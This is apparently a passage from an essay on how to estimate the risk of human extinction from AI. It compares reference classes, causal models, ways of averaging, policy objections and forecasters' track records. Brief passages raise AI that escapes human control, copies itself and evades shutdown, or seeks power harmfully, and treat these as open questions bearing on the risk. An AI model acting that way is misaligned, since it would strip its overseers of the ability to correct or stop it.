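These calculations use the arithmetic mean. With the geometric mean of the odds, a 29% weight on the mammals would give only 0.6%, and reaching 10% would require a weight of 75%. The estimate from death tolls would then matter too, since lowering it to 0.0001% would raise the required weight to 88%. But the arithmetic mean is the right one here because the classes stand for rival hypotheses about what AI will be like.

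### Replacing base rates with a causal model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people use the outside view to end conversations. Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion rather than end it. Someone who distrusts every class can instead list the steps that would lead to extinction, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities.

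In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses conditional probabilities in this way and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the probability of each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Most of that comes from the one case in eight in which every step has a 90% probability and the risk is 73%. In the other seven cases, the risk is 8.1% or less.

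Bates therefore prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. This can be true even if the overall probability is much higher. In the example, someone who has to act without knowing which of the eight cases is real faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, even though most of the cases are mild. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defended the geometric mean as a reasonable default for such estimates but granted that there was also a case for the ordinary mean.

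A causal model also needs a source for the probability of each step. Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because physics supplies much of this information. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasts of when AI will match people assume that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but even if that were right, it would not show whether people would lose control of AI.

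Causal reasoning is more useful for weighting the reference classes. The species class would deserve more weight if AI stopped depending on human labour, and less if developers found a reliable way to give AI the goals they intended.

### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these options as a basis for policy. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and call the difference between AI and other cases "a matter of degree, not kind". For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%. The right choice is less clear for geopolitical events. They think extinction from AI is so far from any precedent that past disasters, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution give no quantitative guidance. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control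 of it, and they argue that none of these classes provides evidence about either.

They regard the numbers as guesses if no reference class or theory supports them. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't justify it.

They suspect the guesses are too high as well. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens also gets an infinitely bad score, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to report the higher end of their range. Reporting a high number isn't always a bias, though. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the right overall probability is about 0.5%, which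 is within about a factor of two of the higher end.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that one can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. They calculate that one would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

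Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability between 0 and 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Someone who gives 1% to each of 1,100 such events expects 11 to happen, but on average only five or six will. A large test could therefore reveal who exaggerates small risks. It still wouldn't show that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI, which is the harder objection to answer.

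If no reference class is suitable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the record of past deaths can't justify the sceptics' 0.1% any more than the fate of the mammoths can justify 34%. They accept much of this, since they think even the superforecasters' estimates could be far too high and that nobody can know. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody knows how large the danger is, a policy should work reasonably well whether the danger turns out to be large or negligible. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

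It is hard to make policy without at least an implicit probability. Suppose a restriction would remove the risk but do a hundredth as much harm as the disaster. A government that compares expected harms and rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Publishing the number lets others challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, because people find out soon enough whether these were right to learn who is good at making them.

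### Does novelty defeat a base rate?

A base rate drawn from past deaths fails for something new only if that thing changes whatever kept past death tolls down. People who set aside the record often say that AI is unlike anything before it, but that isn't enough, because every new thing differs from its predecessors in some way. Steam engines were new in the eighteenth century, but epidemics still ran out of people to infect. Aircraft did change something relevant, because a traveller can now carry a disease to another continent before falling ill, so distance gives less protection than it used to.

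An AI that could supply itself with power and chips, defeat every army and search for survivors would differ from plagues and wars in the ways that matter. Today's systems still need people to keep them running, so the argument from novelty is about a future AI and is only as strong as the evidence that somebody will build one.

Sceptics can also point out that people said similar things about earlier technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe on the scale in question. Freitas-Groff tried to measure how much reassurance this gives, by counting past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. After n such inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

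0.5 / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff counted inventions in three ways. The resulting estimates of the probability of extinction over fifty years range from 0.6%, based on about 81 inventions, to 6.3%, based on about 7. Surviving so few inventions gives little reassurance, because humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving seven if each had a 49% chance of causing extinction.

The formula depends heavily on its starting assumption that extinction and survival are equally likely before any evidence. Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2), would nearly double the results. Freitas-Groff treats the estimates as closer to an upper bound, because they leave out everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

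The sceptics' reply looks much stronger with a different list. Freitas-Groff also collected alleged causes of extinction that researchers had tried to quantify, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Their average chance of causing extinction within fifty years is 0.005%, about 700 times lower than the average for frightening inventions. That list may be too reassuring, since most of those dangers don't pursue goals and it includes only those that researchers knew how to measure.

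The reply works well against anyone whose whole case is that AI is new, because novelty can make old evidence less relevant but isn't itself evidence of danger. The reply is weaker against someone who explains which of the old limits AI would remove, since most earlier technologies removed none of them.

### What do forecasters' track records show?

Another way to choose is to trust whoever has forecast AI best so far. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had given to four AI results that later occurred.

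| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. Together they probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor much closer to that of a single result than to the factor of about 65 that independent results would give.

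The experts' advantage in forecasting AI didn't extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which was right only for AI.

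Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, so picking the best short-run forecasters doesn't favour a high or a low estimate.

More recent results look worse for the superforecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. In a large survey in December 2024, the median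 AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later revised this to 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on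 employment and economic output by now.

### Pace and danger

A forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI did not necessarily underestimate the probability of extinction. That probability depends on whether sufficiently powerful AI arrives within the forecast period and on whether it then kills everyone, and AI's mathematics scores are evidence about the first.

Faster AI progress can add little to the estimated risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought powerful AI 90% likely by 2100, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.12%. If all of that risk came from such AI, making its arrival certain would raise their estimate only to 0.13%. A faster pace could matter more if it left less time to make AI safe, or if AI displaced people as the main force in the world long before the median sceptic's date of 2450.

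Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. The answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy mattered less. The concerned group would learn most from the results of research on controlling AI, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

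Better forecasters may not settle the matter soon. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that both have repeatedly underestimated AI. About a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred first. Whether superhuman AI would kill everyone if somebody built it is a conditional question.

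The mistakes about pace are still a reason to trust the sceptics somewhat less. Part of their case against extinction was that the world usually changes slowly, and people who relied on that assumption made poor forecasts about AI. Suppose a reader gave 95% weight to the sceptics' 0.12% and 5% to the concerned group's 20%, for an average of 1.1%. If the errors persuaded the reader to change the weights to 80% and 20%, the average would rise to 4.1%. An average of 10% would require nearly equal weights.
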